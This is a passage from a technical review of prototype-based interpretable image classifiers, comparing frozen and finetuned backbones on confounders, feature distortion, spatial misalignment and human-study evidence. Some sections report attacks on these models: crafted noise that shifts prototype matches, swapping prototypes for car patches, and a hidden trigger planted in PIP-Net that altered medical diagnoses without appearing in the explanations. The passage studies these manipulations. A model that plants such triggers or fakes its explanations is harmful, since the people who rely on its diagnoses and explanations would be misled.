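| Real images | ViT | 82.88 | 73.99 | 88.57 | 92.80 |

When the data contain a confounder and the prototypes are real images, the finetuned VGG-16 beats the frozen one by 6.9 points. The finetuned ResNet-50 is ahead by 1.4, which is within the variation between runs. These results, from a table by Angelov and colleagues, contradict their conclusion that finetuning gives "consistently inferior performance" on such data.

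The drop in accuracy from clean to marked data separates the effect of the squares from the quality of the features. With averages, the finetuned ViT loses 26.3 points and the frozen one 10.0. With real images, the finetuned ResNet-50 loses 11.0 points and the frozen one 5.0. The frozen ResNet-50 is still slightly less accurate on marked data, because it starts 7.4 points lower. The two drops are the same, at about 8 points, only for VGG-16 with real images. Finetuning therefore usually makes the classifier more dependent on the squares, but a weak frozen backbone can still be less accurate on marked data than a finetuned one.

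The frozen version of IDEAL is protected partly because its head has no trained weights, so nothing in it can learn that a blue square predicts an auklet. A trained head could learn this from frozen features if those features encode the square, and the frozen classifiers' losses suggest that they do. ProtoFM's prototype for photographers' signatures and the gazelle classifier's prototypes for vegetation came from trained heads on frozen backbones. A linear probe trained on the marked birds would show how much of the protection comes from freezing.

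The explanations can also fail to show why the classifier made a mistake. For an unmarked photograph of a black-footed albatross, one of the marked species, the finetuned ViT's three nearest prototypes are all sooty albatrosses. A user would see that the classifier had confused two similar birds, but not that the missing square caused the mistake. To find the cause, the user would have to look through the black-footed albatross prototypes and notice the squares.

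The frozen ViT classifies this photograph correctly, but by a narrow margin. The nearest black-footed albatross prototype is at a distance of 39.120, and the nearest sooty albatross prototype is at 39.138. Even the farthest prototype, a groove-billed ani, is at 39.925. Because these distances are so similar, the example provides little evidence of how well the frozen features recognise the bird.

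### Features finetuned for a different task

Angelov and colleagues also finetuned a ViT on CIFAR-10's ten categories and then used its features to classify CIFAR-100. Accuracy was lower than with the original frozen features for every way of choosing prototypes:

| Prototypes | Original features (%) | Features finetuned on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 72.39 | 63.86 |
| xDNN | 76.24 | 64.55 |
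| K-means averages | 79.12 | 73.49 |

Finetuning on CIFAR-10 raised the accuracy of k-means prototypes on its test images from 95.6% to 98.5%, so the features did generalise to new images of the same categories, although Angelov and colleagues describe the effect of finetuning as overfitting. The features lost information that the ten categories don't require, such as the differences between kinds of flower. The researchers finetuned each backbone only once, so the exact size of this loss is uncertain.

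This specialisation affects prototypes even on the original task. With the finetuned ViT, using random training images as prototypes gives about the same CIFAR-10 accuracy as using k-means averages (98.6% and 98.5%). If almost any picture of a car works equally well, the features of all cars must lie close together, so showing the user a prototype adds little to the label "car". With frozen features, the choice of picture matters more, so a nearest prototype with the same pose or colour is more likely to reflect a real similarity.

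After finetuning, the choice of prototypes makes no significant difference with the ViT, but it does with at least one other backbone. With a finetuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and 12 prototypes per class, accuracy is 53.8% when the prototypes are random images and 73.8% when they are averages. Angelov and colleagues' statement that the choice makes no significant difference after finetuning is therefore too broad.

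### How finetuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a network whose layers are all linear. It proves that when the pretrained features are good and the new data is very different from the training data, finetuning distorts the features and so does worse than a linear probe on the new data, although it does better on data like the training set.

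As a small example of the mechanism, suppose an image has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct score is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained feature is $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so it already equals the correct score. The head multiplies this feature by a weight $v$ that starts at 2. All the training images have $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$.

| | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) |
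|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finetuning | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |

The linear probe can change only $v$, so it reaches the correct value. Finetuning with small gradient descent steps changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until the training images get the right score. It never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in every training image. The finetuned model's scores are therefore correct on the training images but 82% too high on the new kind of image.

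The theory is about accuracy, but the same distortion could make prototypes less consistent. Before finetuning, the feature has the value 1 for both kinds of image, as it might for a wing seen from the side and from below. After finetuning, the values are 0.55 and 1, so a prototype that matched one view would match the other less closely than before.

The remedy proposed in the same work is to train a linear probe first and then finetune. In the example, the probe already gives the right score, so there is no error left to distort the feature. With real data some error remains, but the features should still change less than with a randomly initialised head.

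Later results fit this account without proving it. Zhu and colleagues blame the decline of their unguided prototypes on damage to DINOv2's feature space, and their guiding loss works by tying the features to fixed points in that space. But distortion from a random head can't be the whole explanation, because their head starts with prototypes that already classify 78% of the birds correctly, and these still got worse during unguided training. The objective is probably a second cause, since training on class labels favors any feature that separates the species, whether or not it is confined to one part of the bird.

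### Prompts, adapters and the last few blocks

Several methods adapt a backbone without retraining all of it. *Prompt tuning* keeps the original layers frozen and adds a few trained vectors alongside their input tokens. The patch tokens attend to these vectors, so the features still change.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-Layer Concepts*, measured what this does to explanations. In their own method, IVPT, prototypes shared by all species divide the bird into regions, and the average feature of each region serves as a prompt. It does this in the last four layers, with fewer and larger regions in the later ones. These are their results on CUB with a base-size DINOv2:

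| Method | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts in every layer | 14.6 | 39.5 | 89.1 |
| The same, with prototypes after the last layer | 70.2 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| IVPT | 75.3 | 75.9 | 90.8 |

Ordinary prompts have low consistency, as expected, because they are not meant to represent body parts. Adding prototypes raises consistency by 56 points, and IVPT's more elaborate design adds another five. As with Zhu and colleagues' networks, the part-finding losses seem to matter more than how the backbone adapts. The effect of the prompts themselves is unclear because Wang and colleagues did not test the same prototypes on a completely frozen backbone.

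IVPT's prototypes can also respond to the wrong part of an image. One that usually marks a bird's legs sometimes responds to a rough branch, and a "shark" concept responds to the texture of water. Wang and colleagues reasonably consider it an advantage that users can see such errors.

Their scores can't be compared directly with those of Zhu and colleagues. They report a consistency of 27.6% for ProtoPNet on a base-size DINOv2, whereas Zhu and colleagues report about 1%. The score evidently depends heavily on details of training and measurement, so comparisons within one table are much safer.

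*Low-rank adapters* are another popular choice. They add a small trained correction to selected weight matrices and leave the originals fixed. There seem to be no published measurements of how they affect prototype quality. Their small size is no guarantee that the explanations survive, because even limited training can do damage. When Pardyl and colleagues followed PIP-Net's official procedure, which unfreezes only the last two blocks of DINOv2, purity on PartImageNet was 20.8% after the label-free stage, compared with 50.7% for their frozen version. (The official procedure also lacks separate prototypes, so not all of the difference comes from training.)

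Training a few blocks can also make explanations more faithful when done for that purpose. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much part-based classifiers depend on information from outside the parts they display. They ran each part through the ViT with no other patches present. On CUB, this lowered the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' classifier by 33 points and that of a ViT version of ProtoPNet by 40. Some of the loss may occur because the networks had never processed isolated parts, but retraining the last blocks and the head on them recovered only some of it.

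Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately from the start. In the main version, the first 36 of DINOv2's 40 blocks stay frozen, and the last four learn to recognise birds from isolated parts and pairs of parts. The class score is the sum of the contributions from these parts and pairs. When the researchers removed a part from the image, IsoPartFormer's explanation predicted the effect with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. Unlike consistency and purity, this measure tests faithfulness directly. The result suggests that what the backbone is trained to do matters more than how many of its weights change.

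### Confounders from pretraining

Freezing the backbone prevents its features from adapting to confounders in the new training images, but it also preserves any confounders learned in pretraining. If most pretraining photographs of gulls included the sea, the features for "gull" and "sea" may be hard to separate. A classifier built on them could favour the label "gull" whenever an image shows water, even if its own training images were balanced.

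Angelov and colleagues mention that pretrained feature spaces may be biased, but their experiment can't detect this because they added the squares only to the new task's images, where a frozen backbone has a natural advantage. Mannix and colleagues came closer to detecting such bias with plates of churros and burgers, where DINOv2's features for a plate apparently depended on the food. This shows that frozen features can mix an object with its setting, but not that a correlation in the pretraining images caused the mixing.

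Finetuning might help in such a case, as Q-SENN's specially trained features did when the scenery changed in TravelingBirds. Researchers could test whether finetuning can undo a bias from pretraining by pretraining two backbones on the same birds, one with each species' usual scenery and one with the scenery shuffled. They could then build the same head on frozen and finetuned copies of both, using balanced training images, and compare accuracy when the scenery changes.

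A readable head may expose a confounder inherited from the backbone, but its ability to correct the problem is limited. Gairola and colleagues point out that a linear probe only reweights the backbone's features, so its explanations mostly reflect what the backbone has learned. The probe can ignore a feature that responds only to the sea. If a single feature responds to both gulls and the sea, the probe has to keep or lose both, unless it can use other features to subtract the sea.

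## What stays unexplained when the backbone is a black box

A prototype explanation shows the user that one region is close to another in feature space and how many points this closeness adds to the image's score. The user can check the points but not why the backbone placed the two regions close together. The regions may share a yellow throat, or only the same lighting or blur. According to *This looks like what?*, it is unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour, shape or both.

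### Matches that people would not make

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet's explanations are readable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person finds them similar. They tested both directions of this condition on three ProtoPNets whose backbones they had trained on CUB.

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested whether prototypes could be made to match parts of an image that make no sense to people. They added crafted noise to correctly classified photographs, changing each colour value by at most 3% of its range, which is too little to see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but matched the bird's stomach in the noisy version, with an even higher score. The network still classified all the noisy images correctly. Noise like this doesn't arise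 by chance, so the test shows only that such matches are possible.

The second test is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the images of 100 of the 200 species and trained the networks on the result. Compressed test images of those species matched their prototypes well. The uncompressed versions look almost the same to a person, but their similarity scores were much lower and accuracy fell, because the networks had learned to use traces of compression as evidence for a species.

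Compression is a confounder here, like the coloured squares in the IDEAL experiment, but it is harder to spot because a prototype that depends on it shows only a bird's head, whereas a coloured square can be visible in the prototype. Medical scans could have the same problem if two hospitals save them in different formats. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

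As with the squares, freezing stops the backbone from learning to use compression traces, but a trained head could still use those that the features already encode. Repeating the JPEG test with ProtoFM's head on a frozen DINOv2 would show whether this happens.

### Pixels outside the highlighted region

A highlighted box suggests that the evidence lies inside it. In a vision transformer this is never strictly true, because every attention layer mixes the patches. In simplified form, a layer updates the token $z_i$ of patch $i$ as follows:

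$$z_i' = z_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\, V z_j, \qquad \sum_{j} a_{ij} = 1$$

Here $V$ is a trained matrix and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from patch $i$ to patch $j$. If 30% of a throat patch's attention is on the reeds behind the bird, the reeds supply 30% of the weight in the sum that the layer adds to the throat patch's token. The next layer mixes the results again. After 12 layers, the token still has the throat's position in the grid, but its content can come from anywhere in the image. Convolutional networks also mix neighbouring regions, though more gradually.

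Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call the resulting mismatch *spatial misalignment*. For each CUB test image, they find the most active prototype and draw a box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. They then alter only the pixels outside the box, in whatever way lowers the prototype's activation most. If all the evidence were inside, nothing would change. They measure four effects:

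- *Location change* is $1 - |b \cap b'| / |b \cup b'|$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the boxes before and after the alteration.
- *Activation change* is $(g - g')/g$, the share of its activation $g$ that the prototype loses.
- *Rank change* is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that become more active than this one.
- *Accuracy change* is the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

The first three are averages over the test images. Janusz and colleagues ran the benchmark on ProtoQuant and published these results beside those of other models. (The table leaves out ProtoTree, because its published row repeats ProtoPNet's in every column but one and is probably a copying error.)

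| Model | Backbone | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Trained, convolutional | 23.70 | 24.00 | 13.50 | 76.4 / 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | Trained, convolutional | 11.20 | 31.80 | 4.50 | 80.8 / 76.0 |
| TesNet | Trained, convolutional | 3.40 | 16.00 | 2.90 | 81.6 / 75.8 |
| ProtoViT | Trained, ViT | 2.92 | 21.68 | 1.28 | 85.4 / 82.8 |
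| InfoDisent | Frozen, ViT | 0.11 | 0.37 | 13.66 | 83.7 / 67.2 |
| ProtoQuant | Frozen, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.80 | 11.72 | 0.34 | 87.9 / 86.2 |
| ProtoQuant | Frozen, DeiT-Small (a ViT) | 0.07 | 20.30 | 0.23 | 85.2 / 84.9 |

ProtoPNet's most active prototype loses almost a quarter of its activation even though no pixel in its box has changed. ProtoQuant's decisions are much steadier, and its accuracy falls by only 0.35 points on the ViT and 1.73 on the ConvNeXt. Janusz and colleagues offer this as evidence that a fixed codebook on a frozen backbone makes explanations more reliable.

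The result is encouraging, but ProtoQuant finetunes the backbone on birds before freezing it, so the table doesn't show how general-purpose features behave. The alteration also targets a single prototype, and losing one should matter less to ProtoQuant because it spreads each decision over many codes.

The activation column is the least reliable. InfoDisent's prototypes seem to barely change or move, yet it loses 16 points of accuracy. Janusz and colleagues suggest that separating the channels may keep its prototypes in place. A simpler possibility is that its 0.11 and 0.37 are fractions, while most other entries are percentages. Values of 11% and 37% would fit the loss of accuracy better. ProtoQuant's 0.07 could likewise mean 7%, close to the 6.80 of its ConvNeXt version, in which case the claimed improvement of several orders of magnitude would disappear.

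The activation measure also depends on the formula that turns closeness into a score. In the version of ProtoPNet's formula that Sacha and colleagues use, raising a distance from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score by a quarter. ProtoQuant's sharp softmax stays near 1 until a second code becomes almost as close as the first. Sacha and colleagues found a similar effect in TesNet, which stayed robust without its special loss terms, and they attribute that robustness mainly to its similarity function.

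The location column is the most relevant to what a user sees. With the ViT, ProtoQuant's boxes before and after the alteration overlap by about 80%, hardly better than ProtoViT's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to how the boxes are drawn. They may be right, but the user still has to rely on the box.

Sacha and colleagues reduce misalignment through training. They run each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also hide random rectangles in the training images. This helped all four networks they tried, though the second pass made training take about 40% longer. The method can't be used with a frozen backbone, because the head can't change what information a token already contains.

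### Recognising birds by parts of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, asked how much the prototype pictures matter to a classifier. They trained ProtoViT on CUB with three small vision transformers as backbones, which were not frozen. They then replaced the bird prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, or of 13 bird species not in CUB, and measured accuracy on the original 200 species.

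| Backbone | Original prototypes (%) | Birds of other species (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the CaiT backbone, replacing every prototype with part of a car lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. The manipulated DeiT-Small identifies a least auklet mainly by matching its eye to a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches seem to be based on colour, such as blue feathers with blue bodywork.

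Baniecki and Biecek chose replacement patches whose features were already close to those of the prototypes they replaced. Simply using car images when the network first selected its prototype patches gave much lower accuracy, between 68.6% and 77.1%. The experiment therefore shows that a car part and a bird part can be close enough in feature space for one to replace the other as a prototype, but not that any image would work.

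Anyone would notice a headlight on a sheet about auklets. The other bird species are more worrying, because those pictures would look reasonable. Yet with CaiT they give no better accuracy than the cars, so a sensible-looking picture is little evidence that the network uses the resemblance a person sees. (The car collection is also several times larger, which makes a close match easier to find.)

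Models such as PIP-Net and ProtoFM never replace their prototypes with real patches, so this manipulation can't affect them. That is a weak defence, however, because the pictures used to illustrate their prototypes are chosen afterwards, and swapping them would not change accuracy.

In a second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who controls the training can plant a hidden trigger in PIP-Net. The trigger changed the model's diagnosis for about 85% of the skin and bone images containing it, often without appearing in the explanation. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand would not reveal the trigger, because the images that illustrate them don't contain it.

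Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They accept prototypes as a tool for questioning a network but see no reason to trust such networks more than black boxes in high-stakes decisions. For secure applications they suggest concept bottlenecks, because nobody can replace a labelled concept with a picture of a car. They did not test this suggestion, and information leakage means that a concept's name can mislead, just as a prototype's picture can.

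The finding probably extends to frozen backbones, because it concerns closeness in feature space rather than how the features were learned, but nobody seems to have tested this. A simple first test would be to measure how close the nearest car photographs lie to IDEAL's bird prototypes in the frozen feature space.

### Whether people see the same similarities

The largest direct test comes from Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*. They trained six part-prototype networks with ResNet-18 backbones on birds, cars, and a small set of cats and dogs. In one task, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test judged whether a highlighted prototype showed a relevant part of the subject. In another, they saw two prototypes, each paired with the region it had matched, and chose which pair was conceptually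 similar, or answered "both" or "none".

| Network | Prototype acceptable (%) | Match judged similar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes as relevant parts but fewer than half of its matches as similar. The networks therefore often picked out sensible parts but matched them to something that looked different. Davoodi and colleagues used only the most important prototypes for each image, so the poor matches involved prototypes that mattered to the classification.

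In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared human similarity ratings with the scores of ProtoTree and ProtoPNet. For ProtoTree, the correlation was near zero, at 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value apparently means agreement. Neither is statistically significant, and they conclude that people and the model disagree. However, the p-values fit a comparison of only ten points, too few for even a correlation of −0.52 to reach significance. So only the ProtoTree result is good evidence that people and the model judge similarity differently.

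Prototypes are easier to recognise when the classes are everyday things. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people to guess which of ten ImageNet classes a set of prototypes came from. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. But they rated only 27% of the individual ProtoPNet prototypes and 20% of the ProtoTree ones as fully useful for identifying the class, since one clear picture of a snowmobile is enough to guess the class even if the other nine prototypes are vague.

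Human studies are expensive, so some newer work avoids them. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses LPIPS and DISTS, two metrics designed to agree with human perception, and reports matches 17% closer on average than the best earlier method. But both metrics compare images through the features of another trained network, so a good score partly means that two unexplained feature spaces agree. *ProDG* (2026) uses human judges, who rate from 1 to 5 how similar its generated prototypes are to the input image. Davoodi and colleagues consider such fine-grained ratings unreliable because people interpret the scale differently.

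### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in all. In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four classes and had to pick the correct one, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. BagNet, one of the four methods they tested, is a network that adds up evidence from small image regions. These are the results on CUB:

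| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right class picked when the model was correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. When the model was wrong, they picked the right class only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, so the explanations were least helpful in the cases where people needed them. Borycki and colleagues later found that people also tended to accept wrong predictions with EPIC, whose backbone is frozen.

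Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the localisation scores of Grad-CAM maps and participants' confidence. A high score in a pointing game is therefore a poor predictor of how people will respond to a map.

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, although ProtoPNet decides by adding up activations. In their own test, participants saw the ten most active prototypes, with relative activations and a number for each class, and guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.9% for TesNet, but only 48.8% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can belong to several classes.

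The 96% is compatible with HIVE's 54.5% because the participants had different tasks. Davoodi's participants predicted the model's answer, which they could do without looking at the pictures, by noticing which class number appeared most often near the top of the list. The researchers also used only images for which the top ten prototypes gave the same decision as the full set, which was true of 12% of ProtoPool's decisions. The study shows that people can follow the head's arithmetic, but not that they can tell when misleading features have caused the head to make a mistake.

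The choice of examples can somewhat help people judge predictions. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours selected to be consistent with a class. People who saw the selected examples rated wrong predictions as less correct (2.49 against 2.83) and rated correct ones about the same (4.33 against 4.35). They also decided faster, in 12.9 seconds instead of 15.7. For a classifier like IDEAL, however, showing selected examples makes the explanation less faithful, because the nearest neighbours are the images that determined the answer.

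People value explanations even when they gain little from them. HIVE's participants said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate in a low-risk setting (bird identification, for example) and 10.9 points in a high-risk one (driving, for example). Most of the readable heads on DINOv2 lose less accuracy than that. But these participants had believed most of the wrong predictions they saw, so their preference is a poor guide for high-risk uses.

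### More pictures, words and controlled edits

One response is to show more than one match per prototype. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model, ProtoConcept, that treats a prototype as a ball in feature space rather than a single patch. Every training patch inside the ball is an equally good example. If the examples are an orange beak, an orange leg and an orange flower, the user can guess that the prototype responds to colour. But the user has to look at more pictures per decision and still guess what they have in common. If a prototype responds to image compression, ten patches from compressed photographs would still look like ten birds' heads to the user.

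Better tuning can make the examples more uniform. Willard and colleagues tuned ProtoPNet-style models for both accuracy and prototype quality, which they defined as a combination of consistency, stability and a small number of prototypes. Accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points compared with tuning for accuracy alone. The main drawback is computing time, since they allowed 12 GPU-days of tuning for each kind of model. Even when a prototype is perfectly consistent, readers still can't tell from it which property of the part it measures.

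*This looks like what?* suggests having a vision-language model describe each match, for example as a bird's head with orange and blue colouring. These descriptions are easy to produce and read, but the vision-language model is given only the images, not the classifier's features. It would describe the most obvious resemblance, which may not be the one the classifier used. The description could therefore make the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful to the classifier.

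The same review also proposes controlled edits, which do test the classifier itself. If changing a bird's colour switches a prototype off and changing its shape doesn't, the prototype responds to colour. This works with a frozen backbone and needs no training. However, the researcher has to think of the right property to edit, and few would think to remove compression traces. Realistic edits are also hard to make outside computer-rendered datasets such as FunnyBirds.

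A rougher check, which needs no editing skill, is to hide everything outside the highlighted box and see how much of the similarity remains. This applies Tomczyk and colleagues' test with isolated parts to a single match, and it takes one extra pass per prototype. A large drop in similarity would be ambiguous, as in their test, but a small drop would be good evidence that the box shows what the prototype used.

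### Making the backbone readable

The most thorough reply is to replace the backbone. B-cos layers, which Gairola and colleagues used in their probes, collapse into a single matrix for each image. In a network built entirely from them, the features are $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, where $x$ now stands for the pixels. If a head compares these features with a prototype $p$ through a dot product, then

$$p^\top f(x) = p^\top W(x)\, x$$

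and the similarity splits exactly into contributions from each pixel. A user could see whether a "beak" match depended on the beak or the reeds.

*B-cos Networks* (2022) reports that these built-in explanations localise better than every attribution method it tried on either kind of network. However, B-cos networks lose some accuracy. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports up to 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but also a significant drop compared with ConvNeXt networks, which it partly attributes to a training recipe designed for ConvNeXt.

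Training a large B-cos backbone from scratch would also take a lot of compute. *B-cosification* (2024) instead converts existing networks, including CLIP, by finetuning them with a fraction of the original training compute. The converted networks are often more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and their explanations are about as good. Someone has to convert the backbone once, but others can then freeze it and build heads on it.

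The exact sum still has a limit, because nothing explains why $W(x)$ takes the values it does for a given image.

Mensah, Roa and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images*, instead present Dual-IFM, a backbone for photographs of the back of the eye. It uses the BagNet design, in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image, so distant pixels can't influence a highlighted spot on the map of local evidence. The class score is the average of that map. They pretrained the backbone without labels on 802,360 photographs. A second output places each photograph as a point on a two-dimensional map, where users can see, for instance, that images line up by disease severity.

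The table compares Dual-IFM, which has 18.3 million weights, with RETFound, a widely used retinal backbone with 303 million. The scores appear to be AUC values.

| Dataset | Dual-IFM, linear probe | RETFound, linear probe | Dual-IFM, finetuned | RETFound, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.940 |
| DeepDRiD | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| IDRiD | 0.718 | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.764 |
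| Messidor-2 | 0.868 | 0.797 | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Glaucoma Fundus | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.924 | 0.947 |
| PAPILA | 0.729 | 0.577 | 0.648 | 0.689 |
| FIVES | 0.928 | 0.837 | 0.881 | 0.936 |

With frozen features, the readable backbone does better than RETFound on five of the seven datasets and averages 0.846 against RETFound's 0.799. After finetuning, RETFound is slightly ahead on average (0.861 against 0.851). Part of the gap with frozen features comes from a weakness of RETFound, since even a BagNet pretrained on ImageNet averages 0.820 with a linear probe. Still, a readable backbone evidently need not be much less accurate on this kind of image.

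Mensah and colleagues also finetuned Dual-IFM to detect diabetic eye disease and checked its ten most active patches against lesions that experts had outlined. The precision was 0.674, compared with 0.384 for LRP maps of RETFound. This precision measures how plausible the map is. The case that the map is also faithful is based on the architecture, because the map's entries add up to the score and each entry depends only on its own small region.

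Pretraining took almost five and a half days on eight high-end GPUs, or about 1,050 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a network of this size. Mensah and colleagues attribute this to the large feature maps that BagNets keep. The two-dimensional map also loses detail. Nearest-neighbour classification on it averages an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.80 to 0.89 for maps that standard methods computed afterwards from the features of two other BagNets.

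The design suits retinal disease because many of its signs, such as small haemorrhages, fit inside a small square. It is less suited to tasks where the evidence is an object's overall shape or the arrangement of its parts. People may also struggle to read the maps. A BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the most evidence, so HIVE's participants only had to pick the strongest of four heat maps to name the network's prediction. They did this 50.4% of the time on birds the network had classified correctly.
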